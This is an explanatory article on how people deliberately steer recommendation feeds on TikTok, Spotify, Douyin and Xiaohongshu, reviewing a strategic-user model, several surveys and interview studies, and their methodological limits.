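# How users deliberately steer recommendation algorithms

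## How feeds learn from behaviour, and what counts as steering them

A recommender system is software that chooses what to show each user next based on past behaviour, both the user's own and other people's. Such systems pick the videos on TikTok, many of the songs on Spotify and the films on Netflix. Most users rarely state their tastes directly, so the software infers them from what people play, how long they stay and what they skip. Many users know this, and some act on it. They skip a song they enjoy because they do not want many more like it, or scroll quickly past a video they would have been happy to watch. Strategic use, which some researchers call "strategization", means changing how one responds to an item in order to change the items that come later.

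If people sometimes skip things they like, a system that treats every skip as dislike will get their preferences wrong. How serious the error is depends on how the system learns.

### From behaviour to prediction

TikTok opens on a feed called For You, which plays one short video after another without asking the user to choose. TikTok explains how it fills this feed in an introduction to its recommendation system. The system first retrieves a large number of videos that have passed content moderation. For each video, machine-learning models then estimate how likely the user is to like it, share it, finish it, skip it, mark it "Not interested", follow its author, or spend a certain amount of time viewing it. The system combines these estimates into a single score, sorts the videos by score and fills the feed from the top. Finally, it replaces videos that are too similar, for instance because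 they use the same sound.

The estimates draw on what the user has recently watched, finished, liked or skipped, on the accounts they follow, and on settings such as language and region. Netsafe's *Control your scroll on TikTok*, a one-page guide for users, adds the topics a person has searched for. The system also uses other people's behaviour. If two users have engaged with the same two videos, it may predict that the first will also engage with a third video that the second enjoyed. New users have no history, so TikTok offers them a list of interests to pick from. Those who decline get a feed of generally popular videos until the system can use their first likes, comments and replays.

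TikTok has not disclosed the exact weight its algorithm gives each signal. However, TikTok (2023) says that finishing a longer video is a strong indicator of interest and that living in the same country as the creator is a weak one. Fortune (2026) reported that the new joint venture running TikTok in the United States would retrain the algorithm on American data alone, so the weights may now differ between countries.

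The feed collects this evidence quickly, because every swipe supplies an observation, even from someone who never likes a video. Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, obtained the viewing histories of 347 TikTok users, about 9.2 million video views in all. The users left 55% of the videos before the end, mostly before the halfway point.

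Music services work in a similar way. Spotify calls its interpretation of what a listener enjoys a "taste profile", and lists searching, listening, skipping and saving among the actions that shape it. *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), by a Spotify engineer, describes a few core systems that keep track of each person's recent listening, top tracks and top artists, along with a "user embedding", a set of coordinates that places the listener in an abstract space of music. Most parts of the app that recommend songs use these systems.

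The same engineer explains how the method goes wrong. For a long time, Spotify's systems treated everything a listener streamed as representative of their taste. The engineer fell asleep to ambient music, which made up more than 30% of their listening, so their weekly recommendations were full of sleepy piano, although by day they preferred dance music, funk and West African tracks. Parents who play children's songs and people who share an account have the same problem. These listeners were using the service in a way its designers had not allowed for, without trying to influence their recommendations.

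### Explicit and implicit signals

An explicit signal is a direct statement of preference, such as pressing "Not interested" or choosing topics from a list. An implicit signal is ordinary behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as watching, skipping or searching. Explicit signals are clearer but scarcer. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of earlier research that they take effort to give and only a small share of users provide them, which biases the data towards more expressive users. Every session produces implicit signals without extra effort from the user, but researchers have usually treated them as evidence of liking and have had less evidence of dislike.

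Researchers disagree about which signals are explicit and which are implicit. Li and colleagues class a like as implicit. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) class likes and follows as explicit in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, an audit which found that TikTok's feed responds to both kinds of signal. There is a case for each view, since people press the like button deliberately but sometimes do so to thank a friend. Searches are also hard to classify. Kaplan and colleagues use them as an explicit way to signal interest in a topic, but a person who searches for a wedding speech wants one tonight and hasn't stated any wish about next month's feed. When reading a finding about "explicit signals", it therefore helps to check which actions the researchers tested.

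The older distinction also leaves out intention. A fast skip is ordinary behaviour, but a user can also do it so that the system will register it. Li and colleagues named this intentional implicit feedback.

Dwell time, how long a user stays on an item before moving on, is the implicit signal that users can least avoid giving. They can choose not to press the like button, but once a video starts playing, they have spent some time on it. On feeds that play videos automatically, a skip is a very short dwell time. The automated accounts that Kaplan and colleagues ran skipped a video by leaving after 0.2 to 2 seconds.

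In November 2026 the European Union reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The EU wants TikTok to stop using watch time, according to Qué!'s *TikTok, contra las cuerdas* (2026). TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", ChinaTechNews reported in *EU tells TikTok to fix ‘harmful’ For You feed, threatens fines* (2026). If TikTok made the change, scrolling away quickly would become much less useful for steering its feed in Europe, though users who hadn't heard about the change might well keep doing it.

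### The assumption that steering breaks

When engineers infer preferences from behaviour, they usually assume that the behaviour is exogenous, meaning that a response to an item reflects the item and not the algorithm that chose it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) explains that, under this assumption, a person whose tastes stay the same will like a given video with the same probability whichever algorithm recommends it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) gives the example of a skipped YouTube video. Under the assumption, the user would have skipped the video anyway, so YouTube can attribute the skip to the video and recommend accordingly.

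Behaviour can mislead a system even when nobody is steering it, as with the sleep music. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a larger-scale case from a randomised field experiment. A temporary campaign with a social purpose changed what users engaged with. The recommender learned from that behaviour and shifted their feeds between categories of content, and the effect on engagement outlasted the campaign.

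Steering is harder to deal with because users deliberately adapt their responses to the algorithm. A user who believes that one click will bring many similar posts might not click on a post that interests them, but the same user would click if they believed the feed ignored clicks. Not clicking for this reason looks the same in the platform's records as not being interested.

Switching to another signal may not help a platform for long. Suppose Facebook notices that people ration their likes, and turns to dwell time as a more reliable measure. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry argue that users who find out may then start to manage their scrolling, which leaves Facebook with the same problem and less of its users' trust.

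### The naive user and the strategic user

Cen and colleagues expressed the contrast in a small model and later tested its predictions with a custom music player. The model has T rounds. In round t, the platform shows an item Zₜ and the user responds with a behaviour Bₜ, such as "watch to the end", "leave after two seconds" or "watch and press like". The user's payoff, U(Zₜ, Bₜ), depends on both the item and the behaviour.

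"Naive" is a neutral term here for a user who responds to each item in whatever way benefits them most at that moment. Platforms typically treat this behaviour as the ground truth about a person's tastes. TikTok in effect advises users to be naive in this sense when it says that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app".

A strategic user instead chooses a policy, a rule for responding to whatever turns up, so as to maximise the expected total

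U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T),

given a belief about how the algorithm turns earlier responses into later items. With only one round there is no later item to influence, and the two users behave alike.

A user who acts on a mistaken belief about the algorithm is still strategic, because in the model, how the platform actually generates its recommendations doesn't affect what the user chooses. Researchers call a user's informal belief about how an algorithm works a folk theory, whether or not it is correct.

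Cen and colleagues illustrate the model with a cat video, and invented numbers can illustrate when steering benefits the user. Suppose the video is worth 1 if the user watches it and 0 if they skip it. The user believes that watching will turn every later item into a cat video worth 0.3, and that skipping will keep a mixed feed worth 0.6 per item. Over T items, watching yields 1 + 0.3(T − 1) and skipping yields 0.6(T − 1). The last column of the table is for a user who instead believes that only likes affect the feed.

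| Items (T) | Watch | Skip | Watch but do not like, if only likes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 6.4 |

Watching the cat video is the better choice up to T = 4 items, and skipping it is better from T = 5. The naive user watches it whatever the value of T. The user's opinion of the video is the same at four items and five, so a system that takes the skip as dislike has misjudged a video the user would have enjoyed.

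If the user instead believes that the service counts likes and ignores viewing time, and pressing like brings no pleasure in itself, the best tactic is to watch the video without liking it. This yields 1 + 0.6(T − 1), which is better than skipping at every length. Two people with identical tastes will therefore leave different records of their behaviour if they hold different beliefs about what the service counts.

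If the second user is wrong and the service does count viewing time, they get the cat videos anyway and end five items with 2.2 instead of the 3.4 they expected. If the first user is wrong and only likes count, they have given up a video worth 1 without improving their feed.

The model leaves out the effort of departing from naive behaviour, for which the 2023 version subtracts a penalty. In the example, a penalty of 0.3 for skipping would delay the switch from the fifth item to the sixth. Valuing each item separately is also a little artificial. The drop from 1 to 0.3 stands in for boredom with repetition, and Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their payoff function does not capture a preference for variety as such.

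### What steering is not

Someone who no longer likes cat videos will also skip them. That person is a naive user whose tastes have changed, and a system that responds by showing fewer cat videos has learned correctly. When users steer, they change their behaviour although their tastes have stayed the same.

Recommendations can also change people, which makes it harder to say what counts as steering. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommended content on purpose, to keep repeated exposure from shifting their original opinions. These users look ahead, as strategic users do, but they do so to protect their own opinions. Their behaviour is steering only if they also intend to change what the system shows them.

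Users can also be torn about what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The paper's model splits the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a considered "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. Whenever an item appeals to system 1, the user moves straight on to the next item. System 2 decides whether to leave only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1. Sessions can therefore run long even when system 2 gets very little from them, so a platform that cares only about its users' welfare can still make them worse off if it treats long sessions as a sign of happiness.

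Steering and inner conflict both undermine the idea that behaviour reveals preference, but they are separate. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry describe inconsistent preferences as neither necessary nor sufficient for strategic behaviour. The cat-video user has no inner conflict, and someone who watches gossip clips until two in the morning and regrets it wasn't trying to influence the feed. Inferring preferences from behaviour can also produce opposite errors in the two cases, overestimating how much the guest who empties the bowl wants chips and underestimating how much the user who skips the video likes cats. Both can occur in one person. A user who knows their weakness for gossip may scroll past it quickly at lunchtime so that there is less of it to resist at night.

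Creators also adapt to algorithms, for example by changing what they make and how often they post. Cen and colleagues treat this as a distinct phenomenon, because creators want to reach other people's feeds, while users who steer want to improve their own. Some behaviour falls between the two, because viewers can also try to influence other people's feeds. Li and colleagues cite research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared videos partly for this reason, to resist the suppression of marginalised identities.

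## Surveys: how many people do it, and the reasons they give

Researchers can't distinguish a strategic skip from a sincere one in a platform's logs, so the simplest way to find out how many people steer is to ask them. In several surveys since 2022, mostly of Americans paid to fill in online questionnaires, usually between half and two-thirds of respondents have said they steer in some way. These figures are hard to compare because the researchers asked different questions and counted different answers as steering.

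### One hundred TikTok users

For *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023), Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata surveyed US TikTok users in December 2022 and January 2023. They recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and analysed the 100 complete questionnaires out of 118. Most of the important questions were open-ended, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. They ran the survey mainly as a basis for a mathematical model of users who signal their tastes to a recommender.

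Nearly 60% of respondents said they do something to curate their feed. Some (21%) made sure to watch the kind of content they wanted more of, and 17% relied on explicit signals such as likes and follows. (The paper doesn't make clear whether these two percentages are of all respondents or only of those who curate.) Others watched less of what they didn't want, or did both. A few deliberately watched things they disliked so that TikTok would not stop recommending the whole category.

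The question's wording and placement probably raised the total. It began "Which actions do you take to curate the content you are seeing", wording that assumes the respondent curates. It also came late in the questionnaire, after people had explained in writing why TikTok showed them certain things and not others. The researchers had included some of those earlier questions to get people thinking about the algorithm. Still, about 40% said they did nothing.

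The category is also broad, since it includes watching more of what you like and pressing like on it, which people do even when they aren't trying to steer the algorithm. One respondent said they make sure to press like if they like a certain type of video, which could be either kind of behaviour. They also said they sometimes watch a video twice so that the algorithm notices, which is plainly strategic. The 60% is therefore best read as the share of people who see their feed as something they manage. The share who respond differently from how they otherwise would is smaller, but the survey gives no figure for it.

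The same survey also asked a less direct question, which was what people would do differently if TikTok had a private mode that did not record what they watched. People who avoid certain videos for the sake of their feed should want to watch them in such a mode. The published counts add up to 95.

| Answer to the private-mode question | Respondents |
|---|---|
| No change, no particular reason | 45 |
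| No change, because recommendations would get worse | 14 |
| Would watch content they now avoid being associated with | 10 |
| Would watch content that would otherwise clog their feed | 9 |
| Would explore new kinds of content | 9 |
| Other | 8 |

Respondents called the "avoided" content embarrassing or risky, so those ten people seem to have been protecting their reputation or privacy at least as much as their recommendations. The 18 who mentioned clogging or exploration came closer to strategic use. One of them would search for content they liked but described as "stuff that I wouldn't want to clog my feed".

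The figures of 18 and 60 are far apart but probably compatible. A private mode frees people to watch things they have been avoiding, but it offers nothing to someone who steers by pressing like more often. If both figures are roughly right, many more people steer by adding signals than by giving up videos they would enjoy. People also find it hard to predict how they would behave in a mode that does not exist. Some respondents thought the question was about surveillance and answered that they had nothing to hide.

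The 14 people who feared worse recommendations understood that what they watched affected what TikTok showed them. They were happy with this and wanted TikTok to keep learning.

To test how people would choose a signal, Haupt and colleagues also asked respondents which of three videos they would engage with to see more sport, when none was about sport. Most chose a beard-cutting tutorial over a make-up tutorial or a song performed in a historic venue, and in a second set most chose a weight-loss video. To see less make-up, most chose American football over dog training or a romantic comedy, and weightlifting over dance or feminist hip-hop. When asked to explain their choices, more than half relied on which content is typically for men or for women, and only about 10% on how similar the videos were. The larger group was thinking about what kind of person the system would classify them as.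 That may be a sensible approach if the software compares users with one another, but people who steer this way can end up acting out a stereotype.

### What people say they do, and why

The fullest collection of reasons comes from the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues. After the listening sessions, the researchers asked participants an open question about whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm, or "hide" things from it, on the services they use in ordinary life. The final sample had 657 people, recruited through another paid panel, CloudResearch Connect. Just over half were women, and 45% were 35 or younger.

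Several participants tried to avoid being pigeonholed. One sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from songs they enjoyed, because they might like only one type of song by that artist and did not want a feed full of similar ones. Another said that "what I like today might not be what I will like tomorrow".

One YouTube user went much further, liking videos they disliked, disliking videos they liked, subscribing to dozens of channels and even leaving the room with something playing, all to be "purposefully unpredictable". They found what they wanted through their list of subscriptions. They had more or less given up on recommendations as a guide and used them for novelty. A system that treated their likes and dislikes as real preferences would make worse recommendations than one that ignored them.

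Other participants wanted to reset their recommendations. One had played music they would not normally listen to, or even like, to "throw off an algorithm". Another gave a thumbs-up to particular songs so the service would forget what they had been listening to.

More of the tactics were aimed at getting wanted content than the word "hide" might suggest. When a song by the rock band Blink-182 came up during the experiment, one participant hated it but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band and punk music generally. Another was not keen on the band but hoped that a like would move the selection towards rock. Others had let mediocre songs by a favourite artist play on so that the artist would keep appearing, or left a playlist in one genre running for a day or two. On TikTok, one respondent in Haupt and colleagues' survey gave likes to animal videos and comedy when the feed had become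 too dark. Another watched videos from the "correct" category to the end even when they were dull, skipped those from the "wrong" ones, and deliberately closed the app during a "wrong" video.

Users give likes of this kind to get more of a category, even though they don't like the item itself. The listener who pressed like on the Blink-182 song wanted the system to recommend more punk, not to play the same song again the next week.

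Participants in both surveys described leaving content quickly to influence their recommendations. One participant in the music study clicked away at once from things that did not interest them, because if they lingered "the algorithm may think I am interested". TikTok users described fast scrolling in almost the same terms. Most of these people did not want the content anyway and were only deliberate about how fast they left, so a system that treats the skip as dislike is correct. This tactic is therefore much less of a problem for a recommender than withholding a thumbs-up, although both are strategic.

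Another group wanted to keep other people's activity from affecting their accounts. One participant worried whenever a friend with different taste in music wanted to search for something on their phone. Another avoided linking accounts with others for fear of "poisoning" the algorithm, and a third kept several YouTube accounts so that a link from a friend would not affect the main one. Some used a browser's private mode for things they only wanted to check, or for embarrassing searches that might bring related advertisements. These tactics give the service less information without misleading it about the main account. The separate YouTube accounts even make the main account's record more accurate, since they keep the friend's taste out of it.

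Some tactics were based on doubtful folk theories. One TikTok user talked about topics in front of their phone to get them into the feed. Another would click on a video, leave, click on it again and then search for the subject, but said, "I don't know if that actually works but it seems to."

Some people don't steer. One participant in the music study called themselves "blatantly" honest about their feelings and said that honesty was easier. Another replied that algorithms are a useful tool that can help people make better decisions. Cen and colleagues quote this reply as an example of someone who does not steer, but the participant doesn't say in it whether they do. Answers like this make the whole set hard to count.

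### The 47% estimate

Cen and colleagues estimated that about 47% of participants steer on the platforms they use. To get this figure, they had ChatGPT sort the answers into three groups. An answer counted as definite steering only if the person both expected their actions to affect later recommendations and changed their behaviour for that reason. On average, 28% of answers showed no steering and 25% were unclear.

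ChatGPT sorted the same answers in ten separate sessions, and 47% is the average. The standard deviation across sessions was 19 percentage points, so a result of 30% or 65% in one session would not have been unusual. All of this variation came from the sorting. By comparison, ordinary sampling error in a survey of 657 people is about 4 points either way.

Averaging the ten sessions reduces the standard error to about 6 points if they were independent, but it doesn't correct for mistakes ChatGPT could be making in every session. Cen and colleagues identified themes in the answers by hand, but they give no hand-coded percentage to compare with ChatGPT's. The instructions may have been part of the problem. An answer was a "no" if it showed no steering and "unclear" if it failed to meet both conditions, so a vague reply could fall under either. The share of unclear answers varied most, with a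 standard deviation of 21 points.

The total also depends on how one counts the unclear quarter. It is 47% if none of those people steer, 72% if all of them do, and 62% if one leaves them out.

The wording of the question also encouraged people to answer yes. It gave two examples, giving a song a thumbs-up to get similar songs and not clicking on an advertisement for fear of seeing more like it. Someone who had never thought about the subject could recognise their own behaviour in one of these, or repeat it. Because the question began "Do you ever", having done it once was enough for a yes. The participants had also just finished an experiment about how algorithms learn, in which the researchers had told many of them which behaviour the software was tracking. The person who gave the hated Blink-182 song a thumbs-up was describing the experiment, although the question was meant to be about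 life outside it.

The estimate could be too low. During the experiment, participants who later said they had not changed their behaviour still used the like and dislike buttons more when told that these counted. People may therefore steer without noticing or remembering it, and a survey will miss them. The answers support saying that somewhere between a third and two-thirds of these participants knowingly steer, at least occasionally, but they don't support a figure as precise as 47%.

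### Newer and larger surveys

Two surveys from 2025 used closed questions, which avoid the problem of sorting answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) has the better sample. The project used real people's answers to test whether AI models can stand in for survey respondents. One part asked 591 people, drawn from a panel built to represent the US population, about TikTok and Netflix. Hannah Li, a co-author of the music experiment, also worked on this project, so the two are not entirely independent.

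The other survey is in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a paper mainly about users who act together. On 7 May 2025, it asked 100 Americans on the survey platform Prolific whether they had ever interacted with an item, or avoided interacting with one, in order to change their own recommendations. "Interacting" covered anything from watching to commenting.

Brave Bison, a marketing company, found that a much higher share of users, 88%, had engaged in "training" behaviours, according to Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat*.

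| Survey | What counted as steering | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Haupt and colleagues, 100 TikTok users | Describing any action to curate the feed | About 60% |
| Cen and colleagues, 657 participants | An open answer that ChatGPT classed as definite steering | 47% |
| *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 100 people | Ever interacting with an item to see more of it | 68% |
| *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 100 people | Ever avoiding an item to see less of it | 62% |
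| Peng and colleagues, 234 TikTok users | Rating items to get more or fewer like them | 53% |
| Peng and colleagues, 392 Netflix users | Rating items to get more or fewer like them | 54% |
| Peng and colleagues, 234 TikTok users | Scrolling past unwanted content faster, or changing other behaviour | 51% |
| Peng and colleagues, 392 Netflix users | Scrolling past unwanted content faster, or changing other behaviour | 31% |
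| Decision Marketing, on Brave Bison's survey | Any "training" behaviour, including searches and managing accounts | 88% |

The most informative comparison in the table is between TikTok and Netflix, because the same researchers asked the same questions about both. People were equally likely to use ratings to steer either service, but changing their ordinary behaviour to do so was 20 percentage points more common on TikTok. With samples of this size, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The design of the two services may explain it. TikTok users can signal a preference each time they leave a video, while Netflix users mostly pick titles from a menu and have less to scroll past. A figure for one platform is therefore not a reliable estimate for another, even for the same kind of behaviour.

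The TikTok figure is also striking because about 69% of the respondents used the app for only a few hours a week or a few hours a month. Yet half of all the TikTok respondents ticked one of the two options for steering through ordinary behaviour. Ticking these options doesn't prove intent, however, since someone can scroll past an unpleasant video faster than usual out of irritation, without trying to change their feed. The wording on ratings is more precise because it includes the purpose of rating.

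Likes can mislead a recommender even when users aren't trying to steer their own feeds. In the survey by Peng and colleagues, 11% of TikTok users said they watch or like things they don't particularly like, to be polite or to support the creator. In the Prolific survey reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 32 of the 100 respondents had interacted with something, or avoided it, to change what other people see. Of the 20 who had interacted for this reason, 16 wanted to promote particular sources that they liked or supported. One had liked, shared, saved and commented on a video by a woman raising money for a personal cause. Twenty, including some of the same people, had avoided interacting, and 8 of them described trying to keep harmful content from spreading. One had ignored a sensational news post on Facebook so as not to boost it, which a recommender could wrongly interpret as a lack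 of interest in news.

### Who answers these surveys

People on Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch Connect and Prolific do online tasks for strangers who record what they do, so they are probably more aware than most people that software may be tracking them. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their open-ended answers are not necessarily representative of the general population. The Mechanical Turk sample was more than 80% white and included very few people under 30, an unusual age mix for a survey about TikTok. Even the panel that Peng and colleagues used, which was designed to be representative, consisted of people who had already completed about 145 minutes of questionnaires and agreed to answer more.

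Nearly everyone in these groups is aware of algorithms. In the Prolific survey, 92 of 100 people believed that their interactions affect what they are shown, and about nine in ten of the TikTok users in the panel study chose the same explanation. But the Lisbon Council reports a 2025 survey by the consumer organisation Euroconsumers, with 3,351 respondents in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain, in which 42% said they did not notice algorithms shaping their feeds. The questions differ, and a person can agree that algorithms matter when asked about them without ever noticing them in daily use. Still, someone who doesn't notice the algorithm is unlikely to steer it deliberately. If the 42% is anywhere near right for users in general, the share who regularly steer can hardly be as high as two-thirds.

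An older American survey also points to a lower figure. Fortune (2018) reported results from the Pew Research Center on Facebook's news feed. In one age range, 57% of respondents thought that ordinary users have a little control over the feed, and 40% of those had tried to influence it. That is about 23% of the whole group, not counting any who had tried among the 14% who thought users have a lot of control. The platform, the question and the kind of sample all differ from those behind the 2025 figures, so comparing the two can't show a rise.

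Several of these surveys count someone who once liked a song to get more punk the same as someone who steers in every session. They therefore don't show how often people steer, which arguably matters more than how many people do it for a system that learns from every swipe. The Prolific questionnaire asked about frequency, with answers from less than once a week to many times a day, but its published tables give only the numbers who said yes, no or unsure.

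The percentages also don't separate tactics that mislead a recommender from those that help it. People who scroll faster past videos they dislike are giving accurate information with extra emphasis, and the tick-box about scrolling covered only unwanted content. Skipping something one would have enjoyed causes the real trouble. The closest thing to a count of this is the nine TikTok users who would watch "feed-clogging" videos if nobody were keeping a record. A survey could ask about it directly, for instance how many times in the past week someone skipped a song they were enjoying to avoid getting more like it.

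## Interviews: which tactic serves which purpose

Surveys show that many people steer their recommendations, but seldom what someone wanted from a particular skip or search, which interviewers can ask about. Between December 2022 and April 2023, Li and colleagues interviewed 34 people in Mandarin, for 40 to 60 minutes each, about how they used their apps and managed what the apps recommended. Twenty-nine used Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and 24 used Xiaohongshu, or RedNote, which shows a page of posts and lets the user choose which to open. Some also used the video apps Kuaishou and Bilibili, and only one used TikTok.

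Most participants were young: 25 were aged 18 to 25, and 21 were students. They joined through a screening questionnaire or through friends who had already taken part, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured engaged and educated users. Participants also described their behaviour from memory, and the researchers had no logs to check it against. The counts therefore cover only the tactics these participants mentioned and can't be used to estimate how common each tactic is among Douyin users.

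### Splitting implicit signals by intention

Li and colleagues first read the transcripts for recurring themes, then compared these with the usual division into explicit and implicit feedback. The division didn't fit because it treats implicit feedback as natural behaviour, whereas the participants were deliberately clicking, searching and swiping so that the system would infer something.

The researchers therefore divide implicit feedback into two kinds. Intentional implicit feedback is what people do to influence their recommendations, knowing the platform may treat it as evidence of their interests. Unintentional implicit feedback is ordinary use without that aim. They leave the definition of explicit feedback unchanged.

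The same action can belong to either kind of implicit feedback. Nineteen participants had searched to change their feed, and 21 had searched simply to find something out. Two followed accounts to shape their recommendations, while 16 did so for other reasons, such as appreciation. The platform records the same search or follow in both cases, so the distinction describes users well but doesn't give engineers a way to detect intention.

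The table lists everything that participants said they did to influence their feeds.

| Tactic | Type of feedback | Asks for | Participants (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark a post "Not interested" | Explicit | Less | 21 |
| Ignore a post or swipe past it | Intentional implicit | Less | 20 |
| Start a new search | Intentional implicit | More | 19 |
| Click on a post or its comments | Intentional implicit | More | 14 |
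| Stop using the app or switch to another | Intentional implicit | Less | 12 |
| Dwell on a post | Intentional implicit | More | 4 |
| Use or follow hashtags | Explicit | More | 4 |
| Report a post or user | Explicit | Less | 3 |
| Turn off personalisation | Explicit | Less | 3 |
| Choose topics of interest | Explicit | More | 3 |
| Block a user | Explicit | Less | 2 |
| Like a post | Intentional implicit | More | 2 |
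| Follow a user | Intentional implicit | More | 2 |
| Refresh the feed | Intentional implicit | Less | 2 |
| Talk about a topic near the phone | Intentional implicit | More | 1 |

The most common intentional implicit tactic in the interviews was negative feedback, given by ignoring a post or swiping past it, although researchers have usually read implicit feedback as a sign of liking. The count of 20 for this tactic combines two different actions. On Douyin, a swipe ends a video that was already playing, so there is a record of how long the user watched. On Xiaohongshu, ignoring a post means not opening it, and the user may never have noticed it.

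Only two interviewees mentioned liking posts to shape their feed. Most of Li and colleagues' participants who talked about liking and following described them as ways to show appreciation. In the American panel survey by Peng and colleagues, by contrast, about half of TikTok users said they rated items to get more or fewer like them. The two studies covered different countries and apps, and they also used different methods. The survey asked people about the tactic directly, while the interview count depends on what people brought up.

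### Matching the tactic to the aim

Li and colleagues looked for passages in which a participant mentioned both a tactic and a purpose. They counted each pairing of a behaviour with a purpose once per participant, so someone who searched and swiped for the same reason contributed two pairings. Of the 58 pairings that involved intentional implicit feedback, 44 concerned customising the feed. Most of the others concerned browsing or looking for information. The share for customisation was bound to be high because the definition of intentional implicit feedback includes an intention to influence recommendations.

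How people chose between tactics once they wanted a different feed is more informative. Li and colleagues identified four aims.

| Aim | Participants with this aim | Pairings with intentional implicit feedback | Pairings with explicit feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More relevant recommendations | 23 | 18 | 14 |
| More variety | 18 | 24 | 5 |
| Less inappropriate content | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| Privacy | 2 | 0 | 2 |

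People who wanted more relevant recommendations used both kinds of feedback, mainly swiping past posts and pressing "Not interested". Many had noticed that the app learned their tastes well at first but adapted slowly when those tastes changed. One man who already got plenty of badminton videos deliberately spent more time watching videos about snowboarding, his new interest.

Participants who wanted more variety mainly searched for something new. Several worried about being stuck in an "information cocoon", a term similar to "filter bubble", and three of them searched for new topics or clicked on irrelevant search suggestions to get out of it. Another participant started novel searches to "override the overwhelming content". This is probably largely because "Not interested" applies to a single post, while a search can bring in a whole new topic. A person who is bored with a feed full of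 things they like has no particular post to object to. One participant did use the button for variety because she thought niche content would surface once she had marked enough similar posts.

Ten of the twelve pairings for inappropriate content involved explicit feedback. Participants marked posts "Not interested" when they found them disturbing, badly made or full of advertising, and were more likely to report or block when a post contained personal attacks. A control that applies to one post suits this purpose because the post itself is the problem.

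Both people concerned about privacy turned off personalisation, and one had no idea "whether it really worked". In all, three participants tried this setting on Xiaohongshu, for privacy or to avoid becoming addicted. All three turned personalisation back on because the feed had become much less relevant.

With 34 people and only 75 pairings, small differences in the table mean little. The contrast between variety and inappropriate content is large enough to take seriously, although one talkative participant could supply several pairings. This contrast also matters for how a recommender should treat a skip, because someone who swipes past a tenth cat video for the sake of variety may like cats as much as ever. In that case, the recommender should space the cat videos out. Survey respondents raised the same worry about pigeonholing in their open answers. Li and colleagues open their paper with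 a sketch of a design student who fast-skips videos she typically enjoys, but they don't report how many of the 20 participants who ignored or swiped past posts did so with posts they liked.

### Why some people prefer a quiet skip

One reason users swipe instead of pressing "Not interested" is speed. The snowboarder called swiping the quickest way to deal with videos he didn't want, and thought the platform learned enough from it to make the button unnecessary. Others thought the button was for stronger feelings. When the popular Chinese science-fiction film *The Wandering Earth* appeared in one woman's feed, she assumed the system was testing her interest and would stop recommending it if she ignored it. She kept "Not interested" for things she "deeply detested". For users like her, swiping and pressing the button express different degrees of dislike, and a system that weights them equally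 loses that information.

Two participants skipped posts without pressing "Not interested" because they thought the button might do more than serve their own wishes. One woman believed that if many people marked a post "Not interested", it might not reach those who needed it. A doctoral student considered some posts "facets of the real world" that he ought not to mark, even though they didn't engage him. The woman's approach depends on a folk theory that skips affect other people less than button presses do. She may be wrong, since recommenders commonly use one person's behaviour to predict another's, and a video that many people skip immediately could also reach fewer people.

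*Resisting by being invisible* (2026) interprets small everyday tactics on Douyin more politically. It draws on James C. Scott, who used the term "infrapolitics" for resistance too quiet to look like protest. That may describe some users, but not the woman who skipped a post so that strangers could still see it. She didn't object to the algorithm and was trying not to make its recommendations worse for others.

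People also turned to other tactics because the button disappointed them. One participant found that it stopped closely related posts but not somewhat related ones, so she used it less. She and another user said it took several attempts to noticeably reduce similar content. She suspected that the platform was reducing the posts gradually to see whether she would notice.

Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users in the same winter. Nine of them scrolled away quickly to get rid of unwanted content, and only two used the "Not interested" button, which both said was hard to find. In Li and colleagues' study, using the button was slightly more common than scrolling away. The two groups are too small and differ in too many ways to show whether the apps or the people explain the difference.

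### When a tactic seems to fail

One of Li and colleagues' participants was very keen on *Haikyuu!!*, an anime series. She searched for it many times and clicked on related posts, and the app showed her a lot of merchandise. She later moved on to another anime and searched for that, but *Haikyuu!!* continued to fill her feed.

Her search may have added evidence that she liked the new series, but it did not reduce the evidence that she liked the old one. A recommender that adds up evidence of interest would treat her as liking both. To remove the old series, she would have to give negative signals or wait for the old evidence to lose its weight. Another participant had the same problem after watching a single long video to the end. She had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to reduce the effect.

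A search can also bring recommendations on related topics that the user didn't want. One woman looked up exam centres and received posts about good-luck rituals for exams. She didn't believe in the rituals, but the posts made her anxious.

Vera and Ghosh collected many more failures. One of their participants filtered out a list of words including "marriage", "engaged" and "bridesmaids". Videos with those words disappeared, but wedding videos with other hashtags kept arriving. She had expected the system to work out the genre from the list, but the filter only matched words. Blocking had a similar limit, because the next unwanted video usually came from a different creator. One man kept seeing someone he had blocked, who had returned under new accounts. Another wanted to block creators, but his wife, who shared the account and made videos herself, asked him not to because she felt the creators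 weren't at fault. A young woman eventually deleted her account after failing to get rid of "that girl" videos, which show women getting up at five, drinking green juice and working out.

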